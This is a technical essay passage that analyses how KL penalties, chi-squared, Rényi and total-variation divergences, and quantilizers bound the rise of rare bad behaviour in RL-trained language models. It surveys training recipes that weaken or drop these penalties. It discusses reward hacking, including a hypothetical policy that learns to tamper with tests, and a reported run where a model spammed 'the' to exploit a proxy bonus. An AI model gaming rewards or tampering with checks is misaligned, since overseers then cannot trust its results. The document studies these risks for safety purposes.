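Let p be the policy's probability of some bad behaviour and b the base model's. For a response that shows the behaviour, the log-ratio has two parts. One is ln(p/b), which is the same for all such responses. The other compares how the two models divide the behaviour's probability among its possible wordings. Averaged over the policy's bad responses, this second part is itself a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. The same reasoning applies to all the other responses, which gives

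$$p\ln\frac{p}{b}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-b}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}$$

The two sides are equal when the policy multiplies the probability of every bad response by one factor and the probability of every other response by another. Such a policy always exists, so KL alone can't give a tighter limit.

The table shows the highest p the inequality allows when b is one in a million. For comparison, the last column assumes that the worst-case ratio is e raised to the number in the first column.

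| Nats | Highest probability if this is the KL | Highest probability if this is the log of the worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.00027% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.00074% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |
| 13.82 | 100% | 100% |

A KL divergence of one nat is enough for the behaviour to appear in 9.5% of responses because KL is an average over the policy's responses. The log-ratio is about 11.5 nats on the responses that show the behaviour, which adds 1.09 nats to the average. On the remaining 90.5%, it is about −0.1, which subtracts 0.09 and brings the average to one nat.

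Making the behaviour rarer under the base model helps surprisingly little. The terms in the inequality that involve only p add up to at least −ln 2, so p is at most roughly

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln 2}{\ln(1/b)}$$

The limit depends on the base probability b only through its logarithm. If b falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the limit at 10 nats falls from 76% to 39%. With a cap on the worst-case ratio, the limit would fall by the full factor of a million.

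Published KL values are usually averages over prompts, so the limit applies to the averages of p and b over the same prompts. An average of 1 nat could come from a KL of 100 nats on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest. On those prompts, a one-in-a-million behaviour could become certain.

### Three policies with the same KL

Policies with the same KL from the base model can increase the probability of a rare behaviour by very different amounts. By the formula given earlier, best-of-16 sampling has a KL of ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats, when individual responses are very improbable. Its worst-case ratio is 16, so a one-in-a-million behaviour can rise to at most 16 in a million. An arbitrary policy with the same KL could show the behaviour 16.5% of the time, about 10,000 times the maximum rate under best-of-16.

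| Policy with a KL of 1.84 nats | Largest density ratio | Highest probability of the bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| quantilizer with q = 0.16 | 6.3 | 6.3 in a million |
| best-of-16 | 16 | 16 in a million |
| policy that favours the bad behaviour as much as possible | 165,000 | 165,000 in a million |

If an auditor knows that a system uses best-of-16, the limit of 16 in a million holds whatever the score rewards. With only the KL, the auditor has to allow for the last row. KL alone guarantees the 16-in-a-million limit only if it is below 0.00003 nats over a whole response.

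### Rényi divergences and chi-squared

Some measures give more weight to large density ratios than KL does, without depending entirely on the largest. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_y\pi(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{\alpha-1}$$

As α approaches 1, this becomes KL. As α grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the worst-case ratio.

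To turn it into a limit on p, consider only the bad responses in the sum. Hölder's inequality implies that they contribute at least $p^{\alpha}b^{1-\alpha}$, and the other responses can't contribute a negative amount. Rearranging gives

$$p\le\left(b\,e^{D_\alpha}\right)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$$

For large α, the exponent is close to 1 and the limit is close to b times the worst-case ratio. For α near 1, the exponent is close to zero and the formula gives almost no information, so the two-outcome inequality is the one to use for KL.

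The chi-squared divergence is closely related to the order-2 case:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y\frac{(\pi(y)-\pi_0(y))^2}{\pi_0(y)}=\sum_y\pi(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-1$$

It is the average density ratio over the policy's own responses, minus one, and $D_2$ equals ln(1 + χ²). Its limit comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use to compare average rewards under two policies. Applied to a cost of one for bad responses and zero for the rest, the same step gives

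$$p\le b+\sqrt{b(1-b)\,\chi^2}$$

The next table applies each measure to best-of-16. The policy is the same in every row, and only the auditor's information about it changes.

| What the auditor knows | Value for best-of-16 | Highest p when b is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 1.84 nats | 16.5% |
| chi-squared | 7.26 | 0.27% |
| Rényi divergence of order 4 | 2.33 nats | 0.018% |
| Rényi divergence of order 10 | 2.52 nats | 0.0039% |
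| worst-case ratio | 16 | 0.0016% |

The chi-squared limit is about 60 times tighter than the KL limit here, but still about 170 times looser than the limit from the worst-case ratio. For rare behaviours, the chi-squared limit shrinks with the square root of b, so making the behaviour a million times rarer under the base model lowers the limit by a factor of a thousand.

The measures that give tighter limits are also harder to estimate from samples. In the earlier coin example, the policy was a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A typical sequence of 100 tosses had a density ratio of about 3,700, but the average ratio over that coin's sequences is about 2.8 million. Most of this average comes from sequences with around 84 heads, and the coin produces 84 or more in only about one sequence in a thousand. A few hundred samples would therefore usually give a chi-squared value that is much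 too low, which makes the limit calculated from it too low as well. The problem gets worse as α rises, because higher orders depend on even rarer sequences.

### Total variation, shifted positions and base likelihood

Total variation is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities of any one behaviour. Its limit follows from the definition:

$$p\le b+\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_0)$$

For best-of-16, the total variation is about 0.78, so when b is small the limit is about 78% and barely depends on b. A total variation of 0.01 would allow a behaviour to reach 1% even if the base model never shows it, but the KL would then be infinite.

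This makes total variation a poor constraint for training. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about an agent that maximises its reward while staying within a fixed total variation of a base policy. The only actions that become more likely are those with the highest possible expected reward, because moving a given amount of probability uses the same amount of total variation wherever it goes. When the reward is flawed, those actions may be harmful, and the theorem holds even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. Cohen and colleagues prefer KL for safety because a finite KL keeps anything impossible under the base policy impossible. But a language model gives almost nothing a probability of exactly zero, so that guarantee doesn't cover outcomes that are merely very rare.

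The share of shifted positions puts no limit on how much more likely a rare bad outcome can become. Suppose a base model has memorised a 200-token secret, and revealing it does harm only if every token is right. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.933, each is its first choice, but sampling produces the whole secret only about once in a million attempts. With greedy decoding, the same model reveals the secret every time, so the harmful outcome becomes about a million times as likely while the share of shifted positions stays at zero.

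Base-model likelihood gives a useful limit on the policy's probability of bad behaviour, p, only when responses are short or highly predictable. If the behaviour has probability b under the base model, no single bad response can be more likely than b, so each has a score (negative log-likelihood under the base model) of at least ln(1/b). If the policy's responses have an average score of S nats, then p is at most S/ln(1/b). With b at one in a million, this limit is below 1 only when S is below 13.8 nats. A 1,000-token response with a base-model perplexity of 1.2 scores about 182 nats.

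A policy can score well and still do harm every time it responds. This happens if it has collapsed to a single harmful response that scores better than the base model's own outputs do on average.

### Rare errors with very high rewards

The two-outcome inequality concerns the probability of a bad outcome. A rare response can also dominate the average proxy reward if its own reward is large enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error, and ask whether optimising the proxy stays useful as long as the KL is small.

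The answer depends on how often the base model's responses get extreme rewards. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward for the base model's responses has a heavy tail and a finite mean, policies exist with both an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

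Their construction picks a high threshold t and a constant c. It scales up all responses with rewards above t by the same factor, so that their total probability becomes c/t, and scales down the rest to compensate. The rewarded responses then add at least about c to the average, since they occur with probability c/t and each is worth more than t. This is the kind of policy for which the two-outcome inequality is exact, so the KL is roughly

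$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{b(t)}$$

where b(t) is the base policy's probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

For example, suppose b(t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the policy exceeds the threshold 1% of the time, compared with one time in a billion for the base policy, and the KL is 0.15 nats. Raising the threshold to a million reduces the KL to only 0.0003 nats, and the average reward still rises by at least 10. With an exponential tail, b(t) = e⁻ᵗ, the KL would stay near 10 nats however high the threshold.

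The same construction works for a language model, because writing a response only appends tokens to a string and the reward depends only on the finished string. If true utility is light-tailed, it can't rise much when the KL is close to zero. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while utility ends up no higher than the base policy's. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation doesn't increase utility, not that the policy causes a disaster. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training with a KL penalty might well find a different one.

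They also consider an agent that picks at random, in proportion to base probability, among actions whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. This is a quantilizer specified by its threshold instead of by q. If the error in the proxy is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average utility returns to the base level as the threshold rises. The 1/q bound on harm still holds, but the selected actions eventually score high only because of the error.

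When the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, raising the threshold makes average utility grow without limit, provided that utility has no upper limit and the error's tail meets slightly stronger conditions. This can fail without independence. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, utility follows a standard normal distribution and the error averages zero at every level of utility. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when utility is between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. Very high proxy rewards then come almost entirely from large errors on responses with utilities between −1 and 1, so average utility can't grow without limit. The paper gives its limit as zero, but the correct limit is 1, because responses with a utility near 1 need the smallest errors to pass the threshold.

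#### Tests on reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat. Rewards looked roughly normally distributed for the Pythia-based model on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's text. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could suggest a heavy tail.

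Random sampling rarely finds extreme rewards, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly, using a method originally designed for attacking language models. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary text, but Llama gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, and its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher.

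A small KL divergence protects against a string with a base log-probability of −1,340, because the two-outcome inequality implies that the string can become even slightly common only if the divergence is large. The protection is much weaker for a behaviour that ordinary fluent text can express in many ways, because the base probabilities of all those wordings add up.

The results suggest that these reward models have light tails, but the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error without proving it. Light tails also don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall as optimisation continued. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors and utility are not independent, since policies that exploit errors may also produce features that people dislike.

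#### Making the error heavy-tailed on purpose

One of two further experiments with artificial errors applied best-of-N sampling with N up to 65,536. When the error was normal, utility kept rising with N. When it was lognormal or followed a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution, utility rose and then fell, with the fall starting at around N = 100 to 1,000 in five of six cases. With the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, utility never rose noticeably above zero. Best-of-N makes any outcome at most N times as likely as it was before selection, but even a good limit on harm doesn't guarantee that selection improves anything.

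The other experiment trained Pythia 1B with reinforcement learning. The proxy reward was a reward model's score plus a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared, and the training code adjusted the KL penalty to target a small fixed KL. Partway through, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it repeated the word over and over, and the proxy reward passed a billion. Clipping the reward would have prevented this, and no developer would choose such a bonus, so the experiment shows only that the failure can occur during training.

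### Penalising chi-squared instead

Chi-squared is large for Kwa and colleagues' construction even though KL is small. In the example with a threshold of 1,000, the KL is 0.15 nats but chi-squared is about 100,000. With a threshold of a million, the KL falls to 0.0003 nats and chi-squared rises to about 100 million. A limit on chi-squared would therefore rule these policies out. More generally, if the reward has a finite standard deviation under the base policy, the average reward can rise by at most √χ² times that standard deviation.

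Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising chi-squared for this kind of reason. A response with a log-ratio of 10 receives a penalty of 10 under KL, which uses the log-ratio, but about 22,000 under chi-squared, which uses the density ratio itself.

They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r above zero on the base policy's behaviour. "Reward hacking" then means that a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. Their main theorem is

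$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta\tilde R}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where ΔR and ΔR̃ are the policy's gains over the base policy in true and proxy reward, and the σs are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The proof applies Cauchy–Schwarz to the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, which has a variance of 1 − r² in standardised units.

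If r is 0.8 and chi-squared is 4, for example, the square root of (1 − r²) × chi-squared is 1.2. A proxy gain of 1.5 standard deviations then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375 standard deviations. For best-of-16 with a normally distributed proxy, the best draw averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the square root of chi-squared is 2.69. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement in true reward if r is above about 0.76.

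This guarantee covers average true reward and is least reliable when the main concern is a rare disaster. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward perfectly except for a disaster that occurs once in a million responses and lowers the true reward by a million standard deviations of ordinary reward. The disaster accounts for nearly all the variance of the true reward, so the correlation is only about 0.001 and the theorem gives almost no protection. But a sample of 10,000 responses would probably contain no disaster, so the measured correlation would be 1, and a developer who relied on it would use no penalty.

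#### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in four simulated tasks and in RLHF, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. In tasks with many steps, they also tried penalising differences in the situations the two policies reach (their occupancy measures) instead of differences in their actions. Small changes in each insulin dose, for instance, can add up to blood sugar levels that the base policy would almost never produce. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the occupancy and action penalties are equivalent.

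The table shows the median true reward over five runs. For each divergence, it uses the best-performing variant and penalty strength.

| Task | Chi-squared | KL | Base policy | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −1,150 | −1,250 | −2,280 | −57,380 |
| Pandemic policy | −10.68 | −10.24 | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing | −47,600 | −48,900 | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| RLHF | 16.94 | 16.81 | 16.37 | 9.16 |
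| Tomato-watering grid | 9.17 | 7.07 | 5.86 | 2.35 |

Using a penalty at all mattered far more than choosing between chi-squared and KL. Chi-squared was clearly better in the grid task, KL was slightly better in the pandemic task, and the gap in RLHF was smaller than the variation between KL runs. Choosing the best penalty strength required knowing the true reward, which developers don't know in practice. Chi-squared tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which may be its main practical advantage.

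The occupancy version also relies on a trained classifier to estimate the ratio of two occupancy measures, because nobody can calculate that ratio directly. Such classifiers are often inaccurate when the two distributions are far apart. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a useful policy exists. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which some policy improves both rewards, but the improvement guaranteed by the theorem is never above zero.

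#### A limit on the density ratio itself

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply a similar idea to DPO. Ordinary DPO treats β times a response's log-ratio as its reward, and raises this for preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Their method, χPO, replaces the log-ratio with the sum of the density ratio z and its logarithm:

$$\phi(z)=z+\ln z$$

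This corresponds to penalising KL plus half of chi-squared, as defined above. A chi-squared penalty alone could push some probabilities to exactly zero, which would break the link between rewards and density ratios that DPO relies on.

With this penalty, the ideal policy has a small worst-case ratio. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the values of βφ(z) for two responses to the same prompt can differ by at most R. Density ratios average one over the reference model's responses, so at least one response has a ratio of 1 or less, and its φ is at most 1. For the response with the largest ratio, this gives

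$$z_{\max}\;\le\;z_{\max}+\ln z_{\max}\;\le\;1+\frac{R}{\beta}$$

With R = 1 and β = 0.1, no response can become more than 11 times as likely. A KL penalty with the same β would allow a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible responses. The reference model gives a decent response half the time, an excellent one very rarely, a bad one very rarely, and a useless one otherwise. The preference data happens to include neither rare response, so the learned reward may confuse them and rate the bad one highest.

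Suppose each rare response has a probability of 0.0005 and β is 0.072. The KL-penalised policy then gives the bad response 50% of the time, while the policy with the mixed penalty gives it 0.4% of the time and the decent response 99% of the time. But comparing the methods at the same β exaggerates the gap. If β is 0.15, the KL-penalised policy gives the bad response only 2.6% of the time and the decent one 94% of the time. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to argue that no choice of β fully closes the gap.

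χPO provably needs less preference data when the policy it is compared with has a small average density ratio. Chi-squared divergence matters here because it limits how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 on the reference model's responses, the average absolute error on best-of-16's responses is at most 0.29.

The limit of 1 + R/β resembles a quantilizer's guarantee, but it applies only to the exact optimum of the training objective. A neural network trained on a finite dataset may have larger ratios, which would have to be measured. The limit also doesn't count any movement during SFT, which usually comes before DPO.

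### Why long responses exhaust every ratio-based limit

The logarithm of the worst-case ratio and every Rényi divergence of order above 1 are at least as large as the KL, and chi-squared is at least e^KL − 1. Once the KL over whole responses reaches ln(1/b), where b is the behaviour's probability under the base model, none of these measures can rule out that the behaviour has become certain. This threshold is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million behaviour and 20.7 nats for a one-in-a-billion behaviour.

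A policy that moves by 0.02 nats per token passes 13.8 nats after about 690 tokens. A chi-squared penalty strong enough to keep long responses within this range would let training change very little, even in harmless habits of wording. Much of a model's distance from its base may come from such habits, so the behaviour-level ratio can stay small even when every limit based on whole responses is useless.

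## Does training with a KL penalty make a model a quantilizer?

Some contributors to AI safety forums argue that developers built something like a quantilizer by accident. Developers penalised KL divergence from the pretrained model because outputs degenerated without the penalty, and so ended up optimising a fairly trustworthy distribution by a limited amount. These contributors see the penalty as a neater form of quantilization. Others reply that the main point of quantilizers was Taylor's theorem that no other method gets a better proxy score under the same limit on unknown costs, rather than closeness to a safe policy.

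The claim holds for idealised training, in which rewards have a fixed range and the penalty is strong. Cohen and colleagues likewise describe staying near a familiar policy as a reasonable attempt to avoid catastrophic ones. But real training can end up far from the ideal result, and many recent recipes for reasoning models and agents use a very weak penalty or none.

### The ideal result of the penalty

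The training objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL from the base model. Korbak and colleagues show that the policy with the highest possible value of this objective is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

This ideal policy multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward r(y). Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why nothing does better, take any policy π and average its log-ratio to π* over its own responses. Multiplying the result by β and rearranging gives

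$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The left-hand side is the training objective. On the right, β ln Z is the same for every policy and KL is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

The ideal policy's density ratio for a response is $e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the numerator is at most $e^{1/\beta}$. Z is an average of numbers that are all at least 1, so it is at least 1 too. Therefore

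$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\le e^{1/\beta}$$

This caps the worst-case ratio at the same value as a quantilizer with $q = e^{-1/\beta}$. How much protection the cap gives depends on β. Suppose the base model gives a harmful response once in a million attempts, and a flawed reward scores this response 1 and everything else 0.

| β | Cap on the density ratio | Ideal policy's probability of the harmful response |
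|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.00027% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | about 485 million | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | about 10⁴³ | almost 100% |

At β = 0.1 the cap still means something for very rare harms. At β = 0.01 it is useless.

### How the ideal policy differs from a quantilizer

The KL-penalised policy's density ratio rises smoothly with the reward, without a quantilizer's cut-off. The next table compares the two when the rewards of the base model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

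| Policy | Largest density ratio | KL, nats | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 10 | 2.3 | 0.95 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.90 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.037 | 27 | 2.3 | 0.96 |

The quantilizer earns more reward than the KL-penalised policy when both have the same largest ratio, but slightly less when both have the same KL. Each method is the best for its own constraint. The forum reply is right that a guarantee against unknown costs needs the constraint on the ratio, but this shows only that a KL penalty is a less efficient way to get such a guarantee. If we could be sure that a model was the ideal policy for β = 0.1, the cap would hold for it too.

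In this example the largest ratio is 10, far below the general cap of 22,000. The reason is that Z includes every response that scores at least as well as y, which implies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\le\frac{1}{\text{base probability of scoring at least } r(y)}$$

A response at the bottom of the base model's top 1% by reward can therefore become at most 100 times as likely, however small β is. Only responses whose rewards the base model almost never reaches can come near the general cap.

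This matters most for verifiable rewards, where a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the base model is correct with probability s, the density ratio of a correct response is

$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{1-s+s\,e^{1/\beta}}\le\frac{1}{s}$$

As β approaches zero, the ideal policy approaches the base model restricted to its correct answers, which is a quantilizer with q = s. If the base model solves a problem a quarter of the time, no response becomes more than four times as likely. The forum claim therefore looks much more plausible here than it does from the factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ alone.

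This result requires a KL penalty, though the penalty can be tiny. With β at zero, any policy that is always correct gets the maximum reward, even one that repeats a single solution word for word. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and it can give a long response a very large density ratio. Among the policies that are always correct, a small penalty favours the one that keeps the base model's variety.

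The limit of 1/s is also weak on hard problems. Suppose a base model cannot solve a programming task, but one attempt in a million passes by tampering with the tests. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy tampers every time. An exact quantilizer with q set to one in a million would do the same, so the weakness here comes from the choice of q, and the difficulty of the problem determines that choice.

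### Why training can miss the ideal policy

The cap applies only to π*. By the second equation above, a policy's objective falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its KL from π*. In an earlier example, raising one response's probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³ gave a KL of only about 0.02 nats. If a trained policy differed from π* by the same change, its objective with β = 0.1 would be only 0.002 below the maximum, which is too little to notice in a training curve.

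Korbak and colleagues add that a language model of a given design may be unable to represent π* exactly. In that case, even perfect training would find only the closest approximation.

A less obvious problem concerns the penalty's gradient. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, put the KL penalty directly in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The objective in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI's account of its first reasoning models, uses the k3 estimator for this penalty. k3 gives the right KL on average, but training depends on its gradient. If the code treats the sampled responses as fixed and differentiates k3, the gradient for a response with log-ratio ℓ is

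$$(1-e^{-\ell})\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)$$

Averaged over the policy's responses, the first part of this vanishes, because the policy's probabilities always add up to one. The second part becomes

$$-\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$$

The penalty therefore uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which gives little weight to responses that the reference model rarely produces. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million harmful response with a reward of 1, the optimal probability of that response at β = 0.1 is 2.2% under the intended penalty and 90% under the reversed one.

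*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects the gradient by multiplying k3 by the ratio of the sample's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. Differentiating this product accounts for how the sampling probabilities change, so the penalty acts in the intended direction. The paper reports that the correction made training more stable.

*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) deliberately uses the opposite direction, KL(reference‖policy), with the reference reweighted by reward. It argues that the usual penalty limits a model's performance by stopping it from exploring lines of reasoning outside the reference model's range. A quantilizer-style argument depends on a penalty that discourages responses that are very unlikely under the reference model, and this method relaxes that penalty to improve reasoning.

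The cap also loosens as the range of the reward grows. If rewards span a range R, the cap is $e^{R/\beta}$, so a range of 10 with β = 0.1 gives the same cap as a range of 1 with β = 0.01. A learned reward model may have no fixed range, and if its errors are heavy-tailed, the average reward can be extreme even when the KL is small. GRPO also changes the range, because it divides each reward by the standard deviation within its group of answers. In a group of 16, a correct answer then scores about 2 points more than a wrong one if half the answers are correct, but about 4 points more if only one is. The same β therefore has about half the relative weight on the harder problem.

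Finally, the cap is relative to the penalty's reference model. *Euston* (2026), a study of how to stop a model from agreeing with false mathematical claims, lists DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B as its "base model". This model had already learned to reason during earlier post-training, and the cap would not cover changes from that training.

### Resetting the reference

Some recipes regularly replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy. After the first replacement, the penalty no longer measures distance from the original model. If every stage uses the same reward and reaches its ideal policy, each one multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. After k stages the result is

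$$\pi_k(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the ideal policy for a single stage with a coefficient of β/k. In the example with the harmful response and β = 0.1, the first stage raises its probability from one in a million to 2.2%. A second stage, with the reference reset, raises it to 99.8%. Without the reset, further training with the intended penalty would leave it at 2.2%.

DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model in *DeepSeek-R1* that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. It replaced the reference model every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run, so the penalty applied to the distance from the pretrained base for only the first 4% of training.

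The main DeepSeek-R1 model went through more stages: SFT on a few thousand examples, reinforcement learning, more SFT, and a second reinforcement learning stage. That last stage ran for 1,700 steps and kept most of the settings from the first reinforcement learning stage. DeepSeek-AI used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 steps and stopped there because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

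Nvidia's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains the purpose of resets more explicitly. It describes prolonged training of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on maths, programming, science, puzzles and instruction-following. As training went on, the KL term could come to dominate the loss, so that each update changed the policy less and less. To counter this, Nvidia replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy and reset the optimiser, mainly when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving.

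The first reset followed a period of instability, and scores kept rising afterwards. This is good evidence that resets help a model learn for longer. But a quantilizer-style argument relies on the penalty eventually blocking further movement, and the reset removes that limit.

### Which recipes still use a penalty?

Lambert's *Lecture 10* reports that the first RLHF work on language models set a target KL and adjusted β by up to 2% per step to reach it. This made runs comparable, but β, and with it the cap on the density ratio, then depended on how the run went. Lambert notes that developers later returned to a small constant β or, in many recipes for reasoning, dropped the penalty.

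*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua University, argues briefly for removing the KL penalty. RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started, but a model that learns long reasoning can move a long way from its initial distribution, so *DAPO* considers the restriction unnecessary. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long outputs, follows *DAPO* in removing the penalty. The argument explains why a penalty could hinder learning, but not why a large distance would be harmless.

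*Scaling Up RL* argues against removing the penalty in its own setting. It suggests that arguments for removal often concern base models without SFT, whereas its starting model could already write coherent reasoning. For this model, a small penalty kept training stable and stopped the outputs from losing their variety.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best penalty strength also varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. A model may therefore have no single β from which to calculate a cap.

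Recipes for training tool-using agents are moving away from the penalty. Lambert reports that the GLM-5 recipe dropped it to speed up improvement, and that the recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. His account of those two families is second-hand, but he also worked on TMax, a recipe for agents that operate a computer terminal. In tests for TMax, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero.

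A published training objective can include a KL penalty that had no effect in training. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains a model to reason between tool calls, prints an objective with a KL term and explains how to estimate it, but its list of settings gives the term a coefficient of 0.0.

The table shows the cap the ideal policy would have under several of these recipes, assuming a reward range of 1 and a penalty in the intended direction. For recipes with resets, the cap applies to each stretch between resets.

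| Recipe | Model before reinforcement learning | β | Cap on the density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1* | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.001, with resets | about 10⁴³⁴ |
| *Scaling Up RL* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.0001, with resets | about 10⁴³⁴³ |
| *Euston* | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.001 | about 10⁴³⁴ |
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B | no penalty | none |
| *DeepTool* | a model after SFT | 0 | none |

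Even in recipes that keep a penalty, the cap of $e^{1/\beta}$ is too large to be useful. The other limit, 1/s, could be much tighter. *Euston* rewards a model for labelling statements correctly as true or false. If the starting model labels a statement correctly half the time (s = 1/2), the ideal policy makes each correct response at most twice as likely. But nobody has shown that the trained model is close to this ideal policy, and with β = 0.001, an extra 100 nats of KL would reduce the objective by only 0.1.

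*Euston* notes that such a low coefficient leaves the policy free to move away from the reference, so it treats a separate test as essential for showing that the model's general abilities have survived.

Removing the penalty doesn't always make the KL grow without limit. Lambert shows a run in which OLMo-2-7B went straight from pretraining to GRPO with β = 0. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL from the reference rose and then fluctuated. Olmo 3's training also omitted the penalty. *RL's Razor* found that training on a model's own outputs tends to favour solutions close to the starting model, but this tendency doesn't cap the density ratio.

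### Limits on drift from the sampling policy

Recipes without a KL penalty usually still limit how far each update can move the model. In each round of reinforcement learning, the current model, called the sampling policy, generates a batch of responses, and training makes one or more updates using that batch. If the updated policy moves too far from the sampling policy, the batch no longer represents what the updated policy would write, and the updates become unreliable.

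GRPO and DAPO limit this drift by clipping. For each token, the training code divides the updated policy's probability by the sampling policy's. DAPO clips this ratio to between 0.8 and 1.28. Once a rewarded token's ratio passes 1.28, that token stops contributing to the gradient. Updates from other tokens can still raise its ratio, so the limit isn't strict.

Clipping limits how fast the model changes but not how far it can end up from the base model, because each round's limit is relative to the policy as updated in the previous round. At a factor of 1.28 per round, a token can go from a probability of one in a million to one in two in 54 rounds. The first reinforcement learning stage of the main DeepSeek-R1 model used a looser setting that allows a factor of 11 per round, so the same change could take six rounds. DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference model every 25 rounds.

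A "KL penalty" can also refer to a penalty on drift from the sampling policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) compares its method with a version of GRPO that has a KL penalty of 0.04. Its controlled experiments trained models from scratch and had no separate reference model, so the penalty used the policy that had generated the current batch. Without this penalty, GRPO's error increased during training when rewards came only at the end of a task. This is evidence that limiting drift from the sampling policy makes training more stable, but it doesn't concern distance from a pretrained model.

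Tool use has made this kind of drift more pressing. Lambert lists several causes: agents may take more than 20 turns per task, training may continue while the model is still generating some responses, and the software that generates text computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. In the TMax experiments, instability increased in tasks with more than ten assistant turns and was absent in those with fewer than five.

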